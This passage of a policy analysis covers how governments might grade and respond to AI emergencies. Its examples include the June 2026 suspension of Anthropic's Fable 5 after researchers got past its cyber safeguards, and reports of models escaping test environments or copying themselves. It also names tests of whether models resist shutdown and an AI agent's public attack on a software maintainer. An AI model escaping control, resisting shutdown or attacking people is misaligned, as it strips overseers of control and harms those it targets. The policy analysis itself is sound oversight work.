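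TC260's January 2026 draft guidance on the security of AI applications had contributors from the emergency management ministry's data centre, two large state banks, Huawei and Alibaba Cloud.

### Using capability thresholds as an early warning

Zhang and colleagues focus more on preventing AI catastrophes than on responding to them. They argue that the first two phases of China's system, prevention and warning, are underdeveloped for AI. China already has security assessments and incident reporting, but few measures to prevent a catastrophe.

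They propose filling the gap with developers' frontier safety policies. The prevention phase would include setting capability thresholds and the safeguards for each, and the monitoring phase would include regularly testing models against those thresholds.

The government could make this compulsory through its existing approval process. A company now documents its training data and its plans for monitoring the model, then passes an assessment that covers 31 security risks. Zhang and colleagues would add a safety policy to the documents and tests for catastrophic risks to the assessment. The policy would have to include several thresholds beyond the current model's abilities, so that the company chose its safeguards before it needed them. TC260 considered some of these risks in a February 2024 draft of the standard, which asked companies to pay attention to AI that might copy itself, write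 malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

In July 2025, the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework with two kinds of thresholds, called yellow lines and red lines. A yellow line is an early warning. When a model approaches one, its developer adds protections and oversight before going further. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to limits on the model's further development or release.

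The red lines cover cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. A model crosses one of them if it lowers the barriers to obtaining and spreading harmful biological agents. To find out how close a model is to that line, developers can use two sets of test questions, WMDP-Bio for knowledge relevant to biological weapons and LAB-Bench for knowledge relevant to laboratory work. Developers are also supposed to predict a model's abilities before they build it and to keep monitoring it after release.

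These colours are easy to confuse with those in the cybersecurity plan, where a yellow warning means that officials expect, or are dealing with, an incident of the second-lowest grade. A yellow line is a capability threshold, so it concerns only what a model can do.

The same difference limits how much thresholds can help in the warning phase. Zhang and colleagues compare capability tests to the sensors that China's earthquake agency uses for early warnings. But those sensors detect an earthquake that has already begun, while a capability test is more like a map of fault lines, which shows where the risk is but not when an earthquake has started. A government would still need a way to learn that someone had stolen a model or that an agent had escaped its operators' control. Zhang and colleagues partly recognise this, because they also want companies to watch for suspicious requests and computing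 providers to look for signs of AI systems copying themselves.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), written mainly by Chinese researchers, also recommends setting capability thresholds in advance for dangers that could be widespread and hard to reverse. It would keep people able to take over a system, reduce its functions, return it to an earlier version or shut it down. The report finds that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed have fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

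Chinese companies have done little of this in public. In December 2024, seventeen of them promised to test their models for safety before release. But Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from their risk evaluations. They add that three Chinese companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and none had done so. Western companies can also abandon their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development, and Zhang and colleagues see this as a reason to put such policies into binding rules.

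Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their proposal. Capability thresholds work best for dangers that people have foreseen and can measure, so they may do little against the most novel threats. The thresholds also depend on good tests, well-chosen levels and companies that keep their commitments. Rules set by the government may be too rigid, while companies that police themselves may hide or underreport problems. Safety policies also help little once an emergency has begun. At that point, Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies restrict access to the dangerous model, including for their own staff, that computing providers cut off the hardware it needs to spread, and that experts vetted in advance help with repairs. They don't assign these measures to the four grades.

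## What can a government do at each level?

A government worried about an AI model can convene officials, demand information from the developer, ask the developer to suspend the model, order a suspension, or warn the public. The early steps need little or no legal power and don't affect users, while the later ones can take a product away from hundreds of millions of people. In June 2026 the US government went from a first meeting to a binding order in about a day, and Anthropic withdrew two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials had no published scale to follow, but the case shows how long each step took and what went wrong.

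The two models are the same underlying system, and Anthropic released both on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5, which has fewer filters, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

### Convening officials

A meeting needs no new law and brings together the people who can authorise stronger measures and, ideally, those who understand the evidence. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House that people could get round Fable 5's safeguards. The Treasury secretary, the White House cyber director and the president's chief of staff then held an emergency meeting, according to the South Korean outlet Digital Today, citing Politico.

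Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the administration's call after about an hour and a quarter, which was slower than it should have been. A list of people at each frontier developer who answer at any hour would save that time.

A scheme could also name the experts who must attend. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* names seven officials who took part in the talks, from the commerce secretary to a policy aide. It doesn't mention anyone from the testing office CAISI, though CAISI staff may have advised the officials in the background.

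### Demanding information

Officials need to know whether a danger is real before they interrupt a service. In June the government and Anthropic disagreed about this after Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code.

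Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but an outside expert also thought the government had overreacted. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen the Amazon report, said the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anyone with access to the other models could have checked Anthropic's claim by giving them the same prompts. CAISI could probably have done this within a day or two. Instead, Anthropic, Amazon and the government reviewed the evidence together over the next two weeks, while the models were offline.

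A government can ask for information without a law, but it needs one to require an answer. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information, and Article 92 lets it conduct its own evaluation of a model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

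California requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days without being asked, but only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Proposals in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a state report published on 16 November 2026, would cut the deadline to 48 hours, and to 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Only the 24-hour deadline would be quick enough for level 2 of the illustrative scale, where officials convene within a day.

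Britain has not yet gone that far. On 12 October 2026 the government announced that it would use frontier AI to strengthen cyber defences. It would also examine stronger legal protections and prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI. According to WAM (2026), the Emirates news agency, the government said two pilot projects had already helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in its systems. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

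Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, objected that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also noted that any duty to report incidents might fall only on the victims, such as the operators of essential services, the technology site ITPro reports. An operator can report that its systems have failed but may not know which model caused the failure. Britain's AI Security Institute tests major American models before release, so officials would know something about a model before an incident, but they would still depend on the developer's willingness to explain what had just happened.

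Demands for information don't directly burden users, but they take up the time of the developer's engineers, who may be the only people able to fix the problem. They also expose trade secrets and details of unfixed vulnerabilities to more people. A short standard form would help with both problems. It could cover which model is involved, whether the incident is continuing, who can stop it, and what the developer has already tried.

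### Asking a developer to suspend a model

A government needs no legal power to ask a developer to suspend a model, and a developer that agrees can act within minutes. The developer can also choose a narrower measure, such as blocking one kind of request. A voluntary suspension disrupts users as much as an ordered one.

Before ordering anything, the US government asked Anthropic to withdraw its models, though accounts of the request differ. Digital Today, again citing Politico, reports that the administration wanted the models down within 24 hours. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that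 he had refused. Amodei maintained that the flaw was narrow and didn't let users escape the safeguards altogether.

The request probably failed because the two sides had not agreed on the evidence. Anthropic says it received only a verbal account of the weakness. A company has little reason to withdraw a popular product on that basis, and a government that has written nothing down will find it hard to show later that its request was reasonable. Under presumed coupling, a level 3 request could include the evidence, the smallest change that would satisfy officials, and a deadline.

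Developers sometimes pause a model without being asked, but a scheme can't rely on this when a competitor would gain from the pause. A company is more likely to comply with a request if it knows that an order may follow. After the June order, a person familiar with the matter told Axios the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would now be reluctant to defy the White House. That reluctance may make future requests more effective, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a company suspended a model willingly or under pressure.

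### How the United States forced the suspension of Fable 5

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. The order barred only foreign nationals from using the two models, whether in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

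This odd result came from the law that officials probably used. Export law distinguishes people by nationality, but an American criminal could exploit Amazon's technique as easily as a foreign criminal could. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the most likely basis was a 2018 export-control act, which lets the Commerce Department send a company a private letter saying it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had never used one so broadly, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports doubts about whether the law lets the government decide who may use an AI system.

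The government has not published the order or its reasons. Amazon's report is the best-supported explanation, because Sacks, Anthropic and Axios's sources all describe it as the starting point. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* gives a second possible motive, which is officials' fear that a Chinese organisation had gained access to Mythos. The two motives are compatible, and concern about China would help explain why the order was aimed at foreigners, although it also covered citizens of allied countries. Some observers suspected the administration was targeting Anthropic over an earlier dispute with the Pentagon, but Sacks denied this.

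Many business customers had built Fable 5 into their own software, which sent requests to it automatically. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to find every such connection, reroute or disable it, and check whether a substitute model met their contracts and data rules. The disruption was smaller because Anthropic's other models stayed available. If every model from a developer had gone offline at once, customers who relied on that developer would have had to move their work to another developer's models.

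The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement as a fragile truce. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. By then it had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so some disruption to users continued after the suspension ended.

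If Anthropic's tests are right, the shutdown removed little danger, because attackers could have got the same help elsewhere. But it pushed the company to fix the weakness quickly. No one can know whether Anthropic could have trained the new filter just as fast with Fable 5 still running, but a temporary block on the requests in question might have protected the public with much less disruption.

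### Other powers to order a suspension

The June order was an improvised use of an export law. The EU has a law specifically for AI, and California's report and a draft federal bill from Anthropic each propose new powers.

| Power | Status | What officials must show | Who decides | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Used in June 2026 | Probably that an activity may contribute to weapons of mass destruction | Commerce Department | Immediately |
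| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Enforceable since August 2026 | That the restriction is necessary and appropriate | European Commission | After a formal request to the provider |
| California report | Recommendation | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or a serious risk of loss of control | State officials, with court review afterwards | Immediately |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Draft | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | When the judge orders it |

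Under Article 93 the Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Although these are called requests, a provider that doesn't comply can face the same fines as one that withholds information. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. This process suits a model whose risks become clear over weeks of testing better than it suits an attack in progress, because Article 93 sets no emergency timetable. The article also applies only to the European market, so a model withdrawn there could keep running elsewhere.

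Under California's proposal, state officials could halt a model immediately. The order would stay in effect during court review unless the developer won a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. These rules supply most of what the illustrative level 4 lacked, including a test for when to stand down.

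The developer would act first, and the state would step in only if the company refused to contain a system or, according to Al Bayan, was unable to. Companies would therefore have to prepare procedures with their cloud providers for halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. Independent testers would regularly check these procedures and test whether a model could resist being shut down or copy parts of itself to other servers. Otherwise, a government might order a shutdown in an emergency and the company might only then discover that it can't carry it out.

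Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a similar shutdown requirement in 2024. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) attributes the new recommendations partly to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The recommendations would also let the state limit the use of AI to design more capable AI. This limit could be a middle step on an alert scale, because it would slow a worrying line of research without taking anything away from the public.

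Anthropic's draft bill, which became public on 16 October 2026, would let the government seek a model's suspension only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model, and no other part of the government could suspend one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Independent evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

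Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or one that criminals used for fraud. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* adds that AI companies might pay the evaluators whose findings could shut them down. The draft would forbid payments that depend on the result, but an evaluator could still fear losing the next contract. California's report suggests considering a stronger remedy, in which officials would assign evaluators to companies.

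The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion resemble California's legal definition of catastrophic risk. A high threshold is reasonable for taking a widely used model offline, particularly if officials can use milder measures on weaker evidence. The greater difficulty is applying these thresholds quickly. Suppose a model helps an intruder break into a hospital network. The number of people at risk depends on which machines the intruder reaches, how long those machines stay off and how well staff cope without them. A judge would have to estimate all this from evidence a few hours old.

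The draft would also override some state AI laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the FRONTIER Act would let the government halt deployment of dangerous models.

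If either the Californian or the Anthropic test had applied in June, officials would probably have struggled to justify suspending Fable 5 on the evidence Anthropic describes. Amazon had shown that the safeguards had a gap, but nobody had reported an attack that used it. California's rule on least restrictive measures would have favoured blocking the technique instead of the whole model. A court might still have upheld the suspension if the government had unpublished evidence of Chinese access.

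### Why suspension fails for published weights

Fable 5 was easy to switch off because its users never had the model itself. They sent requests to computers run by Anthropic or by a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. When the operators stopped answering those requests, everyone lost access at once. Even so, a suspension has to cover every service that offers the model, including other companies' products that have it built in.

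Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and run it privately. A government can order the developer to stop offering downloads, but it can't recall existing copies. Users can also remove the safeguards, share altered versions and run the model offline. Stolen weights pose the same problem, so suspending the original service does little to contain a theft. California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

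In the June case, Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that could write the same exploit code as Fable 5. Its developer, Moonshot AI, is a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights. The US government could take Fable 5 away from Anthropic's customers in an evening, but it had no comparable way to withdraw a model that people had already downloaded.

Governments still have some options for open models, though none is completely effective. They can ask websites to remove the files, ask cloud companies not to run them, and tell the operators of hospitals, banks and power grids which attacks to expect. A large model needs expensive hardware, so cutting off rented computing power may stop casual users, but it won't stop a state or a well-funded criminal group with its own machines. For published weights, the upper levels of an alert scale should therefore rely on defence and public warnings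 instead of suspension. The most effective time to act is before release, when the developer or a regulator decides whether to publish the weights.

### Warning the public

Governments can send a warning to millions of phones within minutes, and they need little extra legal power to do so. The warning helps only if people believe it and know what to do. Emergency planners have learned a lot about both from other hazards.

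A single mistake can cause a false public alarm, as happened in Hawaii on 13 January 2018. A state employee mistook a drill for a real attack and sent an alert to phones across the islands. It said that a ballistic missile was inbound, told people to take shelter and added that this was not a drill. The state took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. An investigation by the Federal Communications Commission found that one person could send the alert without a colleague's confirmation and that the state had no correction ready. An AI alert scheme could easily avoid both faults by requiring two people to approve a public warning and by writing the cancellation message at the same time as the alert.

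Tornado warnings offer better evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings, because forecasters issue so many. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties in places with different false-alarm rates in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in the rate, a fairly typical difference between places, increased expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

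A later study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) by JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto, found no such effect in a survey of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. The actual false-alarm rate in a person's county didn't predict whether that person reported taking protective action. Residents also thought warnings were more accurate than they were.

The two results may both be right. Casualty figures come from real storms, but places with many false alarms may also differ in housing or in the time of day when tornadoes strike, and no statistical model can remove every such difference. Surveys measure individuals directly but rely on self-reports. Together, the two results suggest that false alarms can be dangerous without making warnings useless. AI warnings would be far rarer than tornado warnings, so the public would have little experience to judge them by, and one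 obvious mistake could matter more.

Unclear labels can be as dangerous as false alarms. In January 2018, heavy rain on hills stripped bare by a wildfire caused mudslides that killed 23 people in Montecito, California. Officials had divided the area into mandatory and voluntary evacuation zones. The labels described how strongly officials would insist that people leave, but many residents in the voluntary zone thought leaving was optional and that they were reasonably safe. California has since adopted the terms "evacuation warning" and "evacuation order".

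An AI scheme could easily repeat this mistake. If a government announced a "voluntary suspension" of a model, users might conclude that the risk was small, when "voluntary" meant only that the company had agreed to the suspension. A public alert should state the danger and the instruction separately. For example, the government might warn people that attackers are using AI to imitate calls from banks, then tell them to hang up and ring the number on their card. A warning without such an instruction leaves people worried but no safer, which was a common complaint about the old US colour-coded terrorism alerts.

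Some warnings would also help attackers. If officials announce a weakness before it is fixed, criminals learn of it too. This is a reason to alert the operators of critical services privately at level 3 and to keep public warnings for dangers that people can do something about.

### The case against emergency powers, and the case for preparing them

Some critics expect governments to misuse the strongest measures. In the United States, legislators wrote many state emergency laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, but these laws often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. They may let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and seize private property. The Cato Institute fears that a governor could use these powers against AI before any real emergency occurs. It cites a poll in which 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would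 destroy humanity, and another 46% thought this moderately or significantly likely. When so many people are afraid, a politician could gain from declaring an emergency on weak evidence.

Cato would let governors act in the first hours of a crisis but limit their power after that. A technical body independent of the company involved might first have to confirm a specific kind of incident, such as an AI-driven disruption of the power grid. The declaration would expire within a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approved it. Each renewal would require a new vote and new evidence. Lawmakers would also list which powers apply to AI. A similar time limit on the federal order against Fable 5 would have forced a vote four days before the government lifted the order.

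Independent scrutiny takes time, so a workable compromise would let officials order a short suspension on provisional evidence but require independent confirmation to extend it. This would keep Cato's protection against open-ended emergencies, with a greater risk of short suspensions that turn out to be mistaken.

On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and that he would "rather be safe than sorry". The Cato Institute replied that such claims could become a "boy who cried wolf" moment if a real AI emergency arose later. It cited earlier fears about the Y2K computer bug and the release of GPT-2, an early language model that now looks harmless. It also said a pause could delay benefits such as AI tools that help people respond to natural disasters.

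The tornado research gives this argument limited support. It concerns specific official warnings that told people to take shelter, whereas Sanders was arguing for legislation and invoked no emergency powers, as Cato acknowledges. The argument applies better to a government's own alert scale. If officials used the highest level to express general concern about AI, they would have no higher level to use when a particular system began to cause harm.

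The case for having shutdown powers ready is that officials without them may still act, using laws meant for other purposes. In June the US government had no law designed for suspending a dangerous model, so it used a secret letter under an export law. It gave no public reasons and published no test for ending the restriction. Just Security warns that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option but to issue more private orders like this. Anthropic, which had just lost its most advanced products, still said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

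Cato and the supporters of shutdown powers both want the rules written before a crisis, but they differ on how much proof officials need and how long they may act alone. California is likely to be an early test. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that legislators could introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, wants to put "real shutdown authority into law". Until legislators pass such a law, the state can't order the immediate shutdowns that its own report recommends.

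## What evidence should raise or lower the level?

Four kinds of evidence could change an AI alert level: harm that has already happened, a near miss, a model crossing a capability threshold, and intelligence that somebody intends to do harm. A government that waits for harm will often act late, but one that acts earlier, on test results or reported intentions, will sometimes raise a false alarm because early evidence is usually weaker.

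| Trigger | Who usually sees it first | How early it comes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm already done | Victims, police, operators of the affected systems | After the damage has begun | It can look like an ordinary fault or crime, and thinly spread harm may go unnoticed |
| Near miss | The developer, the operator or an outside researcher | Before serious harm, sometimes by luck | Companies may hide it, and a rise in reports may only reflect better reporting |
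| Capability threshold | The developer | Often before public release | Tests may not match what people can do with the model in practice |
| Intelligence about intent | Intelligence agencies and police, sometimes the developer | Possibly before any attack | People bluff or change their plans, and accidents involve no intent |

### Who sees the evidence

A hospital knows that its computers have failed long before anyone knows whether an AI system was responsible. A developer may be able to see from its logs that a model gave somebody dangerous help, but not what that person did next. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) find that for most types of AI incident, developers hold almost all the early evidence and have the least institutional incentive to report it. They see this as an argument for compulsory reporting.

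Near misses are especially easy to keep quiet because there are no victims to complain. International aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, so crews have less reason to hide them. Neither the EU AI Act nor California's frontier AI law requires a company to report an event solely because it was a near miss. If a government did require such reports, their number would probably rise at first even if AI systems had become no more dangerous. Officials would therefore learn more from the details of each near miss than from the number reported.

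Intelligence about intent can be the first evidence to arrive, but it can also come very late. Russia's military intelligence agency funded an influence campaign that used generative AI to mass-produce fake news articles, and analysts connected the separate incidents months or years after they happened. Gomez and Machado note that some state campaigns produced no signal in any developer's systems, and that only intelligence agencies and investigative journalists detected them.

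Sometimes the developer sees the warning signs. OpenAI closed a Canadian user's account over violent activity but did not tell the police, because the case did not meet its internal test for a credible and imminent risk. The user later carried out a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. With a lower threshold, OpenAI might have alerted the police, but it would probably also have sent them many false leads, since far more people write about violence than commit it.

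Gomez and colleagues leave intent out of their criteria. Officials can rarely establish it in the first hours, and a serious incident needs a response whether or not anyone meant it to happen. Leaving intent out makes sense for an event already under way, but less sense for a threat level, because intent may be much of the available evidence before an attack.

### Eight criteria and three outcomes

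Gomez and colleagues propose a framework for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. Officials work through eight criteria in order and reach one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary, although a national one may be.

1. **Was AI a cause?** Officials record their confidence as high, medium or low. They discard the incident only if they are reasonably sure that AI played no part.
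2. **Is the system in scope?** The framework has no exclusions of its own but defers to those in existing law, such as the EU's exemption for military AI.
3. **Does it need immediate escalation?** Any one of three events is enough: a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the weights of a dangerous model have leaked and nobody has confirmed containment; or the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct the system or shut it down. The precedent is the World Health Organization's list of diseases that countries must always report.
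4. **Is it part of a pattern?** Officials look for recent incidents with the same root cause. They go back about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for a similar setting or group of users, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models. If they find a match, they assess the combined harm.
5. **How severe is the harm?** Officials check ten categories, from physical injury to privacy, and rate each on a five-level scale: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. A 4 or 5 in any category leads to escalation.
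6. **Is it crossing borders?** Officials escalate if they have confirmed harm in two or more countries. They also escalate if harm is still spreading across borders and is either irreversible or impossible to contain without action abroad. Other harm that is spreading across borders leads to an alert.
7. **Does permanent damage in one country affect others?** If so, officials escalate even when the incident itself has stopped spreading.
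8. **Was it a near miss?** Officials issue an alert if the harm would have rated 4 or 5 and the same failure could affect other developers or countries.

In January 2026, security researchers found that outsiders could get into the database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. The researchers obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, and some of the agents' accounts had financial permissions. Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing from the researchers.

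AI's role, the first criterion, is doubtful because this was largely an ordinary security failure. Gomez and colleagues assign it low-to-medium confidence and continue the assessment. No exemption or immediate trigger applies, and there is no earlier incident to group this one with. The harm falls under privacy and financial loss but rates only 2 or 3, because Moltbook closed the gap before any known misuse. The harm isn't spreading and has done no lasting damage abroad. But a criminal who found the gap first could have caused harm rated 4 or 5, and other agent platforms may have the same weakness, so the incident warrants an alert under the eighth criterion. In a variant where criminals use the tokens to move money, the incident escalates.

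A national government could adapt these outcomes to an alert scale. An alert like this one would fit level 2 of the illustrative scale, where officials meet and ask the company for information.

### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five escalated, two led to alerts and three were discards.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers' use of Anthropic's coding tool for espionage | Escalate | Severe harm to critical infrastructure in several countries |
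| Non-consensual sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok | Escalate | Harm in at least twelve jurisdictions |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Cross-border harm, including deaths |
| Russian influence campaign | Escalate | Severity of the linked incidents combined |
| Russian propaganda planted for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severe, lasting harm across borders |
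| Moltbook's exposed database | Alert | Near miss |
| An AI agent's public attack on a software maintainer | Alert | Potential for severe harm if many agents did the same |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmed link to AI |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Military exemption |
| The British Columbia school shooting | Discard | AI was a possible means of detection, not a cause |

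The criteria worked best for sudden, serious incidents in which investigators could trace what the AI system had done. They worked less well for the military case, which would have ranked as the most severe of the ten without the exemption. Gomez and colleagues suggest that officials might refer such cases to another body instead of discarding them.

The researchers tested their own framework in this desk exercise. They wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and made the judgements, with no independent answers to check them against. All ten incidents had already attracted attention, so the test can't show how often the rules would raise a false alarm over routine faults. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide some cases differently, and recommend exercises with policymakers and developers.

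Some of their own results show how easily that could happen. In the psychological harm case, they score the combined harm at 4 in one passage, but elsewhere say that no category scored above 3 and that the incident escalated because it crossed borders. In the AI agent case, they judged that the developer could still intervene, even though nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on. The third criterion requires a confirmed ability to intervene, so a stricter assessor could have escalated the case immediately.

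### How escalation rules miss incidents

One fault in some existing rules is that they wait for confirmed harm. Under California's law, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident also requires harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. A developer could therefore know that someone had stolen a dangerous model and have no duty to report it under either definition.

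Gomez and colleagues would act before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no one can see both the danger and its results. These conditions are fairly strict, so they should keep the list of immediate triggers short.

Other rules miss harm because officials assess each incident separately. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. One image might rate 2 or 3, while millions together could rate 4 or 5. EU financial regulation already addresses this by requiring banks to add together computer failures that share a root cause.

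Some harms have no clear beginning or end, so they can't be counted as separate incidents. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This harm occurs wherever people use the product, so it always meets the test for cross-border harm. If officials raised the alert level for it, they could never lower the level again, and people would soon stop paying attention. But if officials ignored the harm, they could miss a sharp deterioration.

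Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud every day and escalate when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. For chatbots, the trigger would be an abnormal rise in the rate or severity of harm. Detecting such a rise requires a reliable normal rate, which doesn't exist yet. OpenAI counts mental-health risk factors, while Anthropic has measured "disempowerment", such as a distorted sense of reality, and found severe potential for it in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. These measures aren't comparable, and for now each developer in effect decides what rate is normal.

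The severity scale's description of level 4 relies on tangible damage, so psychological distress and loss of dignity rarely qualify. The scale also gives no extra weight to harm to children, who were among the victims of the Grok images.

Some legal tests are also too vague to apply quickly. A duty officer can't determine overnight whether a company has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage is much clearer, but it wouldn't cover a breach that affected 10,000 users and caused documented psychological harm to some of them. The EU's rules for banks are a better model for an alert scale. They combine several moderate thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and effects in two member states. Officials could check most of these within a day.

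### Capability thresholds and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI sets its capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the day before, based on internal tests and expert assessments.

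OpenAI confirmed the classification on 1 September, after more tests. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a Critical model with suitable tools and access can find previously unknown software weaknesses and develop attacks on many well-defended systems without a human directing each stage. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. The company released it two days after confirming the classification, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

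OpenAI itself took the measures that followed. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation of the model, encryption of its checkpoints (copies saved during training) and monitoring of how it uses tools. OpenAI also limited access to the model's strongest cyber functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may flag legitimate work as misuse and slow or stop it, even when it is unrelated to cybersecurity.

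No government is publicly known to have tied an action to the Critical level. OpenAI made its first announcement 25 days before it confirmed the classification and 27 days before the release. Under an alert scheme, officials could have used that time to examine the test results and privately advise hospitals, banks and power companies on which defences to strengthen.

But the classification was a weak reason to declare an emergency. It describes what the model can do with the right tools and access, while most customers get a restricted version. OpenAI also defined the threshold, ran the tests and announced the result. It had a reason to avoid the label, which brought costly safeguards, and perhaps a reason to welcome it, since a dangerous level of skill also suggests an impressive product. A developer with a different policy might not have announced anything about an equally capable model.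 To use these thresholds, governments will need common definitions and independent tests.

A larger difficulty is that models don't usually lose abilities. If a government went to level 3 whenever a model reached Critical, it could be stuck there for as long as the model existed, and other developers would probably build similar models in the meantime. It would be better for the government to respond to a model reaching Critical with a prompt review and stronger routine precautions, and to raise the alert level if something else happened, such as stolen weights or failed safeguards.

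### Acting when AI involvement is only suspected

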